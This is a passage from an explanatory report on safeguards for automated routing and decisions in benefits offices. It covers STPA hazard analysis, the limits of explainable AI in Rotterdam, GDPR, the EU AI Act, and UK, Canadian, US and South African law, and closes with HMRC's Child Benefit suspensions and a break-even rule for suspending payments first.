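| Investigation continues after the doubt has ended | No application stays longer than 10 working days without a written reason | Senior caseworker from another team releases it or writes down the reason | Head of investigations | Day 11 | Load cases aged 9, 10 and 11 days; only the oldest reaches the senior caseworker |
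| Nobody acts when many complaints have the same cause | Five complaints with one cause in a month must reach someone who can pause the router | Complaints staff record the cause of each complaint; auditor reports the pattern | Internal auditor | 2 working days after the fifth | Hide five related complaints, each worded differently, among 100; the report arrives in time |

The rows on missing data and complaints come almost directly from the Avola scenarios. The first row is the weakest because it relies on investigators to disagree with the router, and experiments on human reviewers suggest they may not always do so.

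The office can fail the requirement that an investigator transfer an application within two working days, because an auditor can pull 20 files, compare the dates and find that seven transfers were late. Many offices would replace the whole table with the line "Human oversight is ensured," which an office could claim to meet as long as it employed someone to look at a screen. Avola's register entry has the same weakness, because it gives the caseworker the final say but does not specify how much time the caseworker has or what happens after a mistake.

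Passing a test before launch is weaker evidence than it looks. If the transfer failed one time in ten, all 20 planted applications would still get through about one time in eight. Such a test works well for finding design faults, such as a missing permission or an unread queue, but the office will find rarer failures only by counting them after launch. Staff taking part should not know which applications are planted, or they will treat them with unusual care.

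### Why explaining the model is not enough

A common proposal for making automated decisions safer is explainable AI, a set of techniques for showing why a model produced a result. In *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) used STPA to examine how much explainable AI could have helped in Rotterdam. The city used a machine-learning model to pick welfare recipients for re-examination, based on 315 pieces of information about each person. The model led to 22 per cent of the city's fraud investigations in 2019, although it never officially left the pilot stage. Rotterdam withdrew it in 2021.

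The researchers identified five hazards and considered whether even the best possible explanations would remove each one. They concluded that explanations could reasonably mitigate two of them.

Staff could not tell when to overrule the model because they did not know how it reached its scores. People also rarely complain about a benefit they depend on, and find it hard to argue against a model. Advice on what would lower their score might help them, though perhaps not much in practice. When the researchers tried a standard technique for finding changes to a person's data that would have altered the result, some of its answers involved changing as many as 70 items.

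Explanations could do little about the remaining hazards. Some of the data were unsuitable for judging anyone, and deciding which takes legal and expert judgement. The 315 items also form 49,455 possible pairs, far too many to check each one for bias. The city did not tell people that a model had selected them, and they needed a letter saying so. A finding of "no fraud" did not stop the model from selecting the same person again, and some people were investigated several times. A simple limit on how often the city may investigate someone would address that better than any change to the model.

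Nobody knows how often each hazard occurred, so two out of five does not mean that explanations would prevent 40 per cent of the harm. The count also depends on how the analysts divided up the problem. They worked only from documents, after the city declined an interview, and they accept that others might reach slightly different conclusions. But their main argument does not depend on the exact number, because understanding the model better will not remove a hazard that arises in a letter, a complaints desk or a database.

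The table for the invented office supports this. A note on why the router sent an application to investigation would help an investigator spot a misrouted application, and it might help complaints staff identify a common cause. The other four requirements would work just as well if nobody could explain the router.

### Where the method falls short

STPA can produce a large number of scenarios to review. In *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues (2026) applied it in a large public hospital to a radiotherapy machine that adjusts its beam as the patient moves. Four medical physicists led the work, with a clinical team of mainly two more physicists and two radiation therapists. They derived 108 unsafe actions and 595 scenarios from 21 commands. At that rate, an office with only ten commands would have about 280 scenarios to read.

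The hospital took 61 scenarios further, chosen by asking the clinical team how interesting each one was. A scenario counted as interesting if existing checks did not cover it, if it was new or specific to the machine, or if it would be hard to prevent. This method suits a hospital that already has many safety checks. It could be a mistake in a benefits office, where a familiar failure, such as a letter sent to an old address, may harm more people than an unusual one.

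The hospital had to choose in some way like this because STPA doesn't produce probabilities. Leveson and Thomas defend leaving them out, arguing that software and people do not fail at random with a known frequency, as a mechanical part might. That is a good argument against inventing precise figures, but an office that can afford only three of its six safeguards still has to choose among them. It needs counts of real cases, such as the monthly figures for transfers and re-sorted approvals, to decide which failures to tackle first.

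The results also depend on who does the analysis. *STPA Handbook* claims that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more, but independent evidence is less favorable. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* compared STPA with two other methods. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods were only weakly to moderately stable and accurate. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* concludes that STPA and the older approach of listing how each step can fail may find different causes, which is a reason to use both where the stakes are high.

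*Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, by McCormack, Read and Hulme, reports a more favourable result for STPA, which performed best overall of the four methods tested against a benchmark analysis. But a different analyst applied each method, so the result may reflect the analyst's skill rather than the method. An office could check for this effect with little effort by having two people analyse the same queue separately and comparing their lists.

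Scope is another difficulty. Segeren and colleagues tried to cover a whole national system, including the agencies, ministries and supervisors, and left out specific constraints because they were hard to write at that level. A narrower scope makes constraints easier to write, but the choice of what to exclude is partly subjective. In the thesis behind that paper, *Governing Algorithmic Systems in the Social Domain*, Segeren (2024) adds that STPA deals less well with competing values than a method that starts from what each party wants. The agencies he studied must both serve citizens and act against fraud, and a list of unsafe actions does not show how to balance the two.

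The ombudsman staff in the Avola study had a more basic objection. They doubted that such a diagram would help them, because they are more interested in what happened to a person than in how a system works. One of them described their work as "more about the human interest" and the mapping as a completely different way of thinking. The other noticed that the contact between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

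They added less to the map than anyone else, but one of them raised the problem of out-of-date data, which became the starting point of the scenario about the caseworker. The civil-society advisers added complaint routes missing from the register, including the data protection authority and the courts, and asked whether the risk assessments still applied to the version of Avola in use. Municipal staff explained that the aldermen, the politicians who commission such systems, rely on the results of those assessments when deciding whether to approve one. A vague answer about errors could therefore affect the approval.

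De Troya and colleagues conclude that they could not have found these hazards from the register alone. That is probably true, but the workshops were not their only other source, since the evidence on error metrics came from the impact assessment, which the municipality had agreed to share. The study also had no group of experts working without outside participants, so it cannot show how much the participants added.

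No welfare claimants, caseworkers or developers took part either. The researchers chose organisations that act on claimants' behalf, which is easier to arrange and includes people who have seen many cases. This approach may miss things only a claimant would know, such as why someone leaves an official letter unopened for three weeks. Before the invented office settles on five working days for following up an unanswered letter, its head of correspondence should ask some people who missed a deadline why they missed it.

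## What the law requires when software routes or decides a case

The law fixes some of an office's constraints and time limits. Most of the legal duties begin only when software makes or shapes a "decision", but misrouting often harms people before then. The woman waiting for her Universal Credit advance can appeal against a refusal but not against the model's referral. To work out which safeguards it owes people, an office first has to ask whether routing counts as a decision.

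### When a score counts as a decision

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are explicit consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by EU or national law. When a decision relies on consent or a contract, the person keeps the right to have a human intervene, to give their own view and to contest the decision. Public bodies mostly rely on authorisation by law, where the GDPR requires only "suitable measures" to protect people and leaves the details to the legislature.

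Read literally, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to software that routes applications to an investigator, because a human decides afterwards. The EU Court of Justice weakened that reading in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency gave her only general information and argued that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise she would have had no remedy, because SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score and the lender was unable to.

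How far this ruling applies to benefits offices depends on what happens after routing. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. In the invented office, the 200 misrouted applications and many of the 800 correctly routed ones should end in payment, so the office could reasonably argue that its investigators do not draw strongly on the referral. That argument would fail if they refused 95 per cent of the cases they received. It would be irrelevant if the office stopped payments as soon as a case entered the queue, because the referral itself would then have a significant effect. An office can tell whether the argument holds only by recording outcomes for each queue.

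An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a nominal human reviewer. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes European regulators' guidelines, which rule out avoiding the article "by fabricating human involvement". Under a checklist from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), high-risk processing needs more formal and fail-safe oversight than low-risk processing.

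Some lawyers think the legal concept of an automated decision is itself the problem. Between 2015 and 2020, Britain's Home Office used a tool that graded visa applications red, amber or green, partly by nationality, before caseworkers decided them. The grade determined how much scrutiny an applicant received, but a human signed every refusal. *When is a decision automated* proposes supplementing the legal category with a classification of what such systems do, so that lawyers can work out which rights each one affects. This classification would suit routing better, but courts don't have to follow it.

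The duty to give reasons has become stricter. In February 2025 the EU court ruled, in a case involving the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people can demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a formula alone is not enough. Mike (2026) concludes that explainable AI is legally necessary for people to contest automated decisions, but insufficient without real human oversight and a right to challenge. The Rotterdam study reached a similar conclusion from an engineering perspective.

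Other GDPR rights apply whether or not routing counts as a decision. People can have inaccurate data corrected, and the office must normally pass the correction on to everyone who received the data. Someone who disputes the accuracy of data can also require the office to restrict the use of that data while it checks. National law may limit these rights, and none of them obliges an office to keep paying in the meantime. They also might not have exposed the Dutch "1x1" tick, which staff at the debt collection centre misread.

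### Britain's looser rule

In Britain, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make decisions on the minister's behalf, provided that an officer is responsible for its operation. It is therefore hard to argue that an "automatic approval" is not a decision.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. As *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains, the old rule prohibited solely automated decisions with a few exceptions, while the new one permits them by default. The tighter restrictions now cover only decisions that use special categories of data, such as health records in disability and sickness benefit cases. For other significant decisions, the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

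These safeguards apply only if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The Act requires organisations to consider how far a decision rests on profiling, and it lets the minister specify what counts as meaningful. Critics cited in *Unequal Uncertainty* say this is ambiguous and rewards token involvement. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, was still consulting on guidance in May 2026. Its draft impact assessment, ICO (2026), reports evidence that organisations apply the human involvement test inconsistently.

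On a plain reading, the safeguards protect people whose Universal Credit advances the system approves automatically, who have the least reason to complain, but not those whom the model refers to an employee for a decision. The SCHUFA ruling may not help the second group. British courts may take it into account but do not have to follow it, and it applies when the decision-maker draws strongly on a score, which an employee who never sees the score can hardly do.

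Referred claimants still have some protection. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from London's public-sector technology office, notes that many systems outside Article 22 are still subject to transparency and human review duties under other law. It calls for timely, meaningful and competent reviews, but does not define "timely" in days.

### Narrow tasks under the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, most duties depend on whether a system is high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or merely prepares for an assessment. The preamble's examples of narrow procedural tasks include sorting incoming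 documents into categories and detecting duplicate applications.

A listed system that profiles people, including a router, is always high-risk, however its supplier describes it. Estimating from someone's records whether they are hiding income is profiling, but filing a payslip usually is not. Even so, a misfiled payslip can leave an honest applicant under investigation.

Much of the software in this field may not count as AI under the Act, because the preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. If the invented office's supplier wrote all the router's rules by hand, the Act probably does not apply to the router. It would not have applied to Robodebt's averaging either, which needed only division. The preamble also excludes tax offices' administrative procedures from the high-risk category for law enforcement.

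Suppliers that claim the Article 6(3) exemption must document their reasoning before launch, and authorities can ask to see it, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The European Commission wanted to drop the duty to register exempt systems in an EU database, but lawmakers kept a simplified version, according to the law firm Cooley.

If the system is high-risk, these articles bear most directly on fallback:

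| Subject | Article | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Human intervention | 14, 26(2) | Overseers must be able to override the output and stop the system; the office must give them training and authority |
| Reasons | 26(11), 86 | The office must tell people that it uses the system and, after a seriously adverse decision, explain the system's role |
| Recourse | 27 | Before first use, a public body must plan what it will do if risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints |
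| Logging | 12, 19, 26(6) | The system must log events automatically; supplier and office must each keep the logs they control for at least six months |
| Monitoring | 26(5), 72 | Supplier and office must watch how the system performs; the office must suspend use if it finds a serious risk |
| Contingency | 15 | The system must withstand errors, if necessary through backups; systems that keep learning must limit biased feedback loops |

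An office that deleted its logs at the legal minimum of six months could lose the evidence before the appeal. The claimant in Stevens's article was still waiting for money six months after the suspension, and people stayed on the Dutch watch list for nearly five years.

These duties do not yet apply to most new systems. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on 24 July 2026, postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cooley also lists a deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. In the original Act, that date applied to systems already on the market before the high-risk rules began, so an office buying new routing software should plan for the 2027 date.

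### Canada's broader definition

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is the clearest on routing. It covers federal systems that make or support an administrative decision at any point in the process, even if an officer has the final say. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists examples such as sorting applications by complexity using machine-defined criteria, as well as fraud risk estimates and data matches shown to an officer. It also treats launching an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision in itself. The directive would cover the invented office's router on several grounds.

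The directive does not cover sorting by criteria fixed in legislation, such as age or province, if applying them needs no judgement. This exemption makes sense for a calculator, but such sorting can still put an applicant with a mistyped date of birth in the wrong queue. The directive also does not bind the Canada Revenue Agency, so, as under the AI Act, much of the software for tax checks is not covered.

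A department's duties increase with its system's impact level, which it determines by questionnaire. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 75. A system is at level I if it scores up to 25 per cent of the risk points, level II up to 50 per cent, level III up to 75 per cent, and level IV above that. If the department scores at least 80 per cent of the safeguard points, it deducts 15 per cent from its risk score.

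Suppose a router scores 90 risk points, or 53 per cent, which puts it at level III. With 60 safeguard points, its score falls to 76.5, or 45 per cent, and it drops to level II. Rewarding safeguards is reasonable, but this reward exempts the router from other safeguards. Under the instructions, departments that do not know the answer to a question should choose the lowest-scoring one. On a risk question, a department's lack of knowledge therefore makes a system look safer, much as the Dutch municipality's uncounted errors made Avola look safe.

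The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and senior officials' accountability, as the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* records. Its draft for the amendments, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), sets out the following steps:

| Level | Human role | Explanation | Outside experts | Approval |
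|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | System may decide; staff check quality and can override | General account published | None | Assistant deputy minister |
| II | Same as level I | Individual reasons for a refusal as well | At least one | Assistant deputy minister |
| III | Staff review the output and make the final decision | Same as level II | At least one | Deputy head |
| IV | Same as level III | Same as level II | At least two | Treasury Board |

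Under the questionnaire's current guidance, human involvement and expert review still increase with the level, while monitoring and recourse are compulsory at every level. The draft also told departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and overrides, and use them to find and correct problems. That would address the concern about complaints in the Avola study. The draft called for recourse that was "timely, effective, and easy to access", but again set no time limit.

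Contingency planning is less firmly required. The April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required continuity plans only at the upper impact levels, in case the system became unavailable, and the 2024 draft removed even that requirement. A level II routing system would not have needed a plan under either version, although applications keep arriving when such a system fails. Systems already in use had until 24 June 2026 to comply with the amended directive, according to The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*.

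### American duties begin with the loss of a benefit

The main American protections are older than machine learning and apply however an agency reaches its decision. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their payments. The state must give notice and reasons, let recipients answer the evidence in person, and have an impartial official base the decision on what the hearing established. An agency that relied on a score nobody could explain would struggle to meet these requirements.

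*Goldberg* has limits. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court decided that disability benefits could stop before a full hearing. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of error, how much additional procedure would reduce that risk, and the government's costs. An agency that never counts its mistakes will struggle to show that its risk of error is low. The court has also never held that new applicants have the same constitutional protection as people already receiving a benefit, though statutes give applicants appeal rights in many programmes.

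The US Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 sets a rule for data matching that is close to the invented office's first safety constraint. An agency may not stop, reduce or finally deny a federal benefit because of a covered match until it has independently verified the information, apart from a narrow exception for certain reliable data. It must also tell the person what it found and how to contest it, then wait for the programme's response period to end, or 30 days if the programme has none.

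Verification under the Act includes, where relevant, the amount of income, whether the person had access to it, and when they had it. Robodebt's averaging discarded the timing of income. But the Act covers only certain matches involving federal agencies or federal benefit programmes, and an agency can comply by sending a case to an investigator for verification, so the Act offers little help to someone who waits for weeks in the wrong queue.

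The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, comes closer to regulating routing. It applies to federal AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on people. Agencies must test and monitor such systems, train the staff who oversee them, provide a fail-safe where feasible, and offer timely human review and appeal where appropriate. They must stop using a system that does not comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum does not bind states, so it does not cover the food stamp tools in Michigan or Nevada.

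Rules like these have to be enforced. Michigan's MiDAS system sent out false fraud accusations more than 40 years after *Goldberg*, and the state's highest court did not confirm until 2022 that the victims could seek damages for due process violations.

### South Africa's automated grant refusals

South African judges are now considering a system that plainly makes decisions, because it refuses people money. About eight million people receive the Social Relief of Distress grant of R370 a month. Applicants apply online, and the South African Social Security Agency compares their details with government databases and bank records. In the High Court judgment on the scheme, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Twala (2025) notes that under regulations issued in April 2022, the bank check prevailed whenever the two conflicted.

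Applications then fell from over 15.8 million to just over 8.1 million, and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The bank check cannot explain the whole drop, because the same regulations also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350 a month.

Two lawyers from the centre that represented an intervener in the case describe in Daily Maverick how the check can go wrong. An unemployed woman collects money from relatives for her aunt's funeral, and the system rejects her because money has reached her account. She could not have explained the deposits on appeal, because the rules barred new evidence. The state conceded in court that the appeal was too narrow and needed to become a full rehearing.

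The groups that brought the case put the error rate of the database checks at 33 per cent and the share of appeals rejected at 99 per cent, Roberts (2026) reports. An appeal that rechecks the same data would produce a high rejection rate even if the data were wrong, so the rate alone doesn't show that the original decisions were right. The groups had to gather much of their evidence themselves, including 79 affidavits from grant applicants, according to the Institute for Economic Justice.

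In January 2025 the High Court found several of the regulations unconstitutional. It ordered the government to accept applications in person and to raise the grant and the income limit progressively. According to The Conversation's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the court also struck down the automated vetting. The case centred on the rights to social assistance, dignity and equality, so the challengers did not need to show that the process was "solely" automated.

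The government appealed, which ordinarily suspends such an order. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, it warned that the ruling could cost up to R139 billion a year. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that the judges asked whether the government's kiosks and other help were enough for people without phones or internet access. The judges reserved judgment. allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant* reports that the social development department has since told Parliament it cannot finalise its policy on basic income support until they rule. Designers can treat the High Court's findings as a warning, but the findings are not settled law while the appeal is pending. The state's concession about appeals is already useful, because any office can check whether its own appeal process accepts a payslip that the first decision-maker never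 saw.

### What the designer still has to decide

In some countries, general administrative law adds narrower duties, such as forwarding an application that reached the wrong authority or, in German tax law, checking some automated cases at random. But an office could comply with every regime in the table and still have no time limit for moving a misrouted case.

| Regime | Does routing count as a decision? | Main duties bearing on fallback | Left to the designer |
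|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | If it has a significant effect itself, or the later decision draws strongly on it | Safeguards such as human intervention and a way to contest; intelligible reasons; correction of data | Who can move a case, how quickly, and whether payment continues |
| EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | The test is high risk: AI that profiles people to assess benefit eligibility qualifies | Override and stop functions, explanation, monitoring, six months of logs | What error rate triggers a stop; how to repair past cases |
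| United Kingdom | Not if a human is meaningfully involved in the decision that follows | Information, representations, human intervention and a way to contest | How to make involvement meaningful; time limits; protection for referred cases |
| Canada | Yes, unless fixed legal rules do the sorting without judgement | Monitoring and recourse at every level; a human final decision at levels III and IV | Time limits; transfers between queues; continuity plans at lower levels |
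| United States | Generally not, until an agency acts against the person; federal AI guidance may apply earlier | Hearing before welfare stops; verification, notice and a waiting period after a match; human review of high-impact federal AI | Delay in the wrong queue; errors that never lead to a refusal |
| South Africa | The pending appeal concerns refusals, not routing | Under the suspended High Court order, applications in person; the state accepts that appeals should allow new evidence | How to check income fairly; what applicants live on while they appeal |

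## What happens to the person while a case is in doubt

American states must offer welfare recipients a hearing before ending their payments, but most of the laws described so far let an office decide whether to continue, reduce or suspend payments while it checks a doubtful case. Each of these safe defaults will be wrong for some people, because the office has to choose before it knows who is entitled.

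HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, has recently tried two of them on Child Benefit, which goes to about 6.9 million families. It pays £27.05 a week for a first child and £17.90 for each further one. Claimants must normally live in the United Kingdom. After the first claim, HMRC may have no contact with a family until the child turns 16, so if the family emigrates without reporting it, the payments can go on for years.

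### The missing payroll check

In 2024, HMRC ran a pilot to test whether travel records could identify claimants who had emigrated. It gave the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, the details of 200,000 claimants picked at random. The Home Office compared them with airline data and sent back the details of those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC knew that the comparison could not establish where anyone lived. Airlines supply passengers' details before departure, so the records include people who never boarded, and Britain does not collect border data when people leave.

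Experienced staff first checked payroll tax records for signs that a claimant was still working in the UK. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), this check removed 527 of 4,183 matches. HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 claimants as soon as it opened an enquiry. It found 61 per cent of them ineligible, against 50 per cent in its other Child Benefit checks, and took this as support for suspending payments at the start of an enquiry.

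HMRC had planned to use staff with experience of similar work on tax credits for the full rollout, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. The payroll check takes judgement, for example about gaps in pay or a company director's salary, and HMRC thought it too complicated for beginners. At a workshop in May 2025, staff moved the check to the end of the enquiry, by which time the payment would already have stopped. No senior official was responsible for the whole exercise, and nobody formally assessed the risk. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, later told Parliament that the aim was to "streamline the process" (Dunton, 2025, *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*).

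The pilot's success rate therefore came from a process that HMRC no longer used. Families who had travelled to countries in the European Economic Area now also received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, which HMRC had not tested. The Home Office now searched five years of travel instead of one, and HMRC discovered this only after the rollout had begun. Some enquiries concerned absences from before the child was born.

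Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and immediately suspended the payment in each. HMRC stresses that staff, not software, made every decision to suspend. But without the payroll check, those staff had little evidence except the match. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family who didn't travel because their child had a seizure at the airport, but who lost their benefit over the trip anyway.

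The data covered only flights, so a family that flew out of Belfast and came home through the Republic of Ireland and across the land border seemed to have left for good. HMRC sent enquiries to 826 claimants in Northern Ireland, and 744 of them turned out to be eligible.

HMRC recognised the problem in mid-October, when calls from claimants rose and MPs and journalists began raising cases. It still opened more than 9,800 further enquiries, about two fifths of the total, in the weeks beginning 13 and 20 October. It stopped opening new ones at the end of the month.

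HMRC brought back a simpler payroll check for the families already affected, and by mid-November had used it to reinstate 5,327 payments automatically. Other families could confirm by telephone, without documents, that they still lived in the UK. HMRC also gave people four more weeks to reply, backdated the payments it restored, and offered compensation to anyone who could show financial loss or distress.

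The figure of 5,327 families is the best available measure of the harm from dropping the check, although the simpler version gave claimants the benefit of the doubt and might have cleared some whom the original would not. Confirmation by phone probably let some ineligible claims through too, but accepting that risk for the sake of speed was reasonable with so many eligible families waiting for money. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long reinstatement took on average.

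### Why the count kept changing

Marks (2026) told Parliament's Treasury Committee in a letter that, as of 27 July 2026, about 14,400 claimants were eligible and 9,300 were not, with around 100 cases still open. Ineligible claimants made up 39 per cent of closed cases, though for months their share had looked much lower.

| Month | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open | Ineligible share of closed cases |
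|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 | 19% |
| November | 10,800 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 8% |
| December | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 5,700 | 27% |
| February | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 | 41% |
| July | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 39% |

The share rose because eligible families' cases closed first. The payroll check cleared thousands of them in a batch, and other eligible families had good reason to telephone quickly. Families that had emigrated had less to gain from replying, and HMRC could not end their claims until the extended deadline had passed. About nine in ten of the roughly 9,500 cases that HMRC closed in January and February were ineligible. The share then fell from 41 to 39 per cent as some claimants successfully challenged the decision.

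Press reports from the winter gave a worse picture. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* put the number of wrongly suspended families at more than 17,000, or 71 per cent of the total. Timing explains part of the difference, since nearly three quarters of the cases closed by the end of January were eligible and almost half of those later found ineligible were still open. Timing can't explain all of it, because HMRC's table never has more than 14,400 eligible claimants. The early count probably included families HMRC later found ineligible. Marks does not explain the difference.

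The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives a much lower figure, "over 8000", for eligible claimants suspended without warning. That matches the 8,829 people whom HMRC had individually confirmed as eligible by April 2026. It leaves out the 5,327 whom the payroll check cleared, although they had also lost their payments.

Even 39 per cent is only a rough estimate of the share of families that had emigrated. HMRC ends the claims of people who do not reply, so the 9,300 may include eligible parents who never opened the letter or gave up on the form. The relaxed telephone check creates the opposite error, because it may have missed some families that had emigrated.

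### When suspending first is worth it

An office can use this share to choose its default. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged person is ineligible. Let *H* be the harm done by stopping an eligible person's payment, and *L* the money paid to an ineligible person during the check and never recovered. *H* and *L* must be in the same unit, such as pounds.

If the office suspends everyone first, the average harm per case is (1 − *p*) × *H*, because only eligible people suffer a wrongful stop. If it pays everyone, the average loss is *p* × *L*. Suspending first does less damage only if (1 − *p*) × *H* is smaller than *p* × *L*. Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*) × *L* gives the break-even rule:

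**Suspend first only if *H*/*L* is below *p*/(1 − *p*).**

When half of the flagged people are ineligible, the threshold is 1, so the office should suspend first only if a wrongful stop does less harm than the loss from continuing to pay someone ineligible. The last two columns of the table give the threshold in pounds for a family with one child, if HMRC pays for four more weeks. In the first, HMRC recovers none of the £108 it has overpaid. In the second, it fails to recover 46 per cent, or about £50. HMRC thinks it may never collect that share of all tax debt, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC makes progress on tackling tax debt* (2026). The share could well be higher for people who have moved abroad.

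| Group | Ineligible | Threshold for *H*/*L* | Suspend first only if harm is below (*L* = £108) | Suspend first only if harm is below (*L* = £50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, all matches | 54% | 1.17 | £127 | £58 |
| Rollout | 39% | 0.64 | £69 | £32 |
| Northern Ireland | 82 of 826 | 0.11 | £12 | £5 |

The pilot's 54 per cent includes the people whom the payroll check removed, so it is comparable with the rollout. Of the people HMRC actually suspended in the pilot, 61 per cent were ineligible, and the threshold was about 1.6. A check that takes an employee a few minutes can therefore change which default is right.

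*H* is much harder to estimate than *L*. HMRC restores the money in the end, so the harm consists of borrowing, late rent, worry, and the work of proving where one lives in the meantime. Before the rollout, HMRC described the effect on eligible families as a "small additional administrational burden", which leaves out the missing income. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each. If £63 were the true harm, suspending first would have been narrowly justified in the rollout, and only if HMRC recovered less than about a tenth of the overpayments. But £63 is a poor estimate, because only about one in 280 eligible claimants received compensation, and they had to show a loss to get it.

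In Northern Ireland the answer hardly depends on the estimate. Few people would accept that losing a month's Child Benefit without warning, then gathering bank statements and letters from a school and a doctor, does less than £12 of harm. HMRC missed this because it applied one default to everyone, and Northern Ireland's cases were too few to move the overall rate. An office should work out *p* separately for any group whose data it knows to be weaker, and include in that group only the people whose data is affected. In the relaunched scheme, HMRC permanently excludes only Northern Irish claimants who travelled to the Republic. In April 2026 it brought those who had travelled elsewhere back into the scheme, after finding that their rate of ineligible claims was similar to the rest of the UK's.

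The estimate also has to come from a group of cases the office has finished. A manager would have calculated a threshold of 0.09 in November 2025 and 0.69 in February.

### The case for stopping early

HMRC had good reasons to act. It estimates that fraud and error in Child Benefit cost £270 million a year, 2 per cent of spending, and unreported moves abroad are a leading cause. HMRC estimates that the rollout saved about £60 million, even with its problems. Continuing to pay while a case is in doubt also harms some of the people it is meant to protect. A two-child family that forgets to report a move will owe more than £2,300 after a year, and old debts are harder to collect and repay.

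These are strong arguments for finding such cases quickly, but weaker ones for stopping payments before asking the families. Nearly all of the £60 million comes from ending claims that would otherwise have continued, and HMRC could have ended them just as well after a month's notice. Four more weeks of payments to all 9,300 ineligible families would have cost about £1 million if each had one child, or £1.7 million if each had two. Even four months would have cost only about £7 million with two children per family.

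Suspension gives people a reason to reply. In the pilot, HMRC first invited claimants to telephone interviews, and so few attended that it dropped the interviews. But HMRC can still give people that reason by suspending only those who have not replied after a month, as it now does.

Early suspension makes most sense against organised fraud, where *p* is high and a single month of payments can be expensive. When the DWP froze 174,000 suspicious Universal Credit claims, one claimant in ten got the benefit back. If all the others were bogus, the threshold would be 9, and suspending first would be right unless stopping a genuine claim did more than nine times as much harm as continuing to pay a bogus one. Some genuine claimants may have given up, which would make the real threshold lower. A wrongful stop also does more harm here because Universal Credit is often most of a household's income.

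A rule sets a default for a group, but an officer may know something about one family that calls for a different decision. The *Suspension and termination guide* for British benefit staff treats suspension as a discretionary power. Staff must consider the effect on the person and be able to give their reasons. Where possible, the officer who suspends a payment should not be the one who awarded it.

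### Paying in part

Part payment is not always better than paying in full or paying nothing. If harm rose in exact proportion to the money withheld, paying half would do half the harm of paying nothing and lose half the money lost by paying in full. The total damage would lie between the totals for those two options, so one of them would be at least as good.

Harm usually grows faster than the amount withheld, because the first pounds a household loses come out of savings or treats and the last come out of food. Suppose that 39 per cent of flagged people are ineligible, and that continuing to pay them loses £100 each. Suppose also that stopping all payment does £80 of harm to an eligible person, while stopping half does only £15.

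| Default | Harm to eligible people, per case | Money lost, per case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend | £48.80 | £0 | £48.80 |
| Pay half | £9.15 | £19.50 | £28.65 |
| Keep paying | £0 | £39.00 | £39.00 |

With these invented figures, half payment does the least damage. It suits benefits made up of several parts, where the office can hold back the disputed part and pay the rest. A doubt about someone's rent, for instance, is no reason to stop the money they live on. Half payment suits Child Benefit less well, because a family that has emigrated is usually entitled to none of it.

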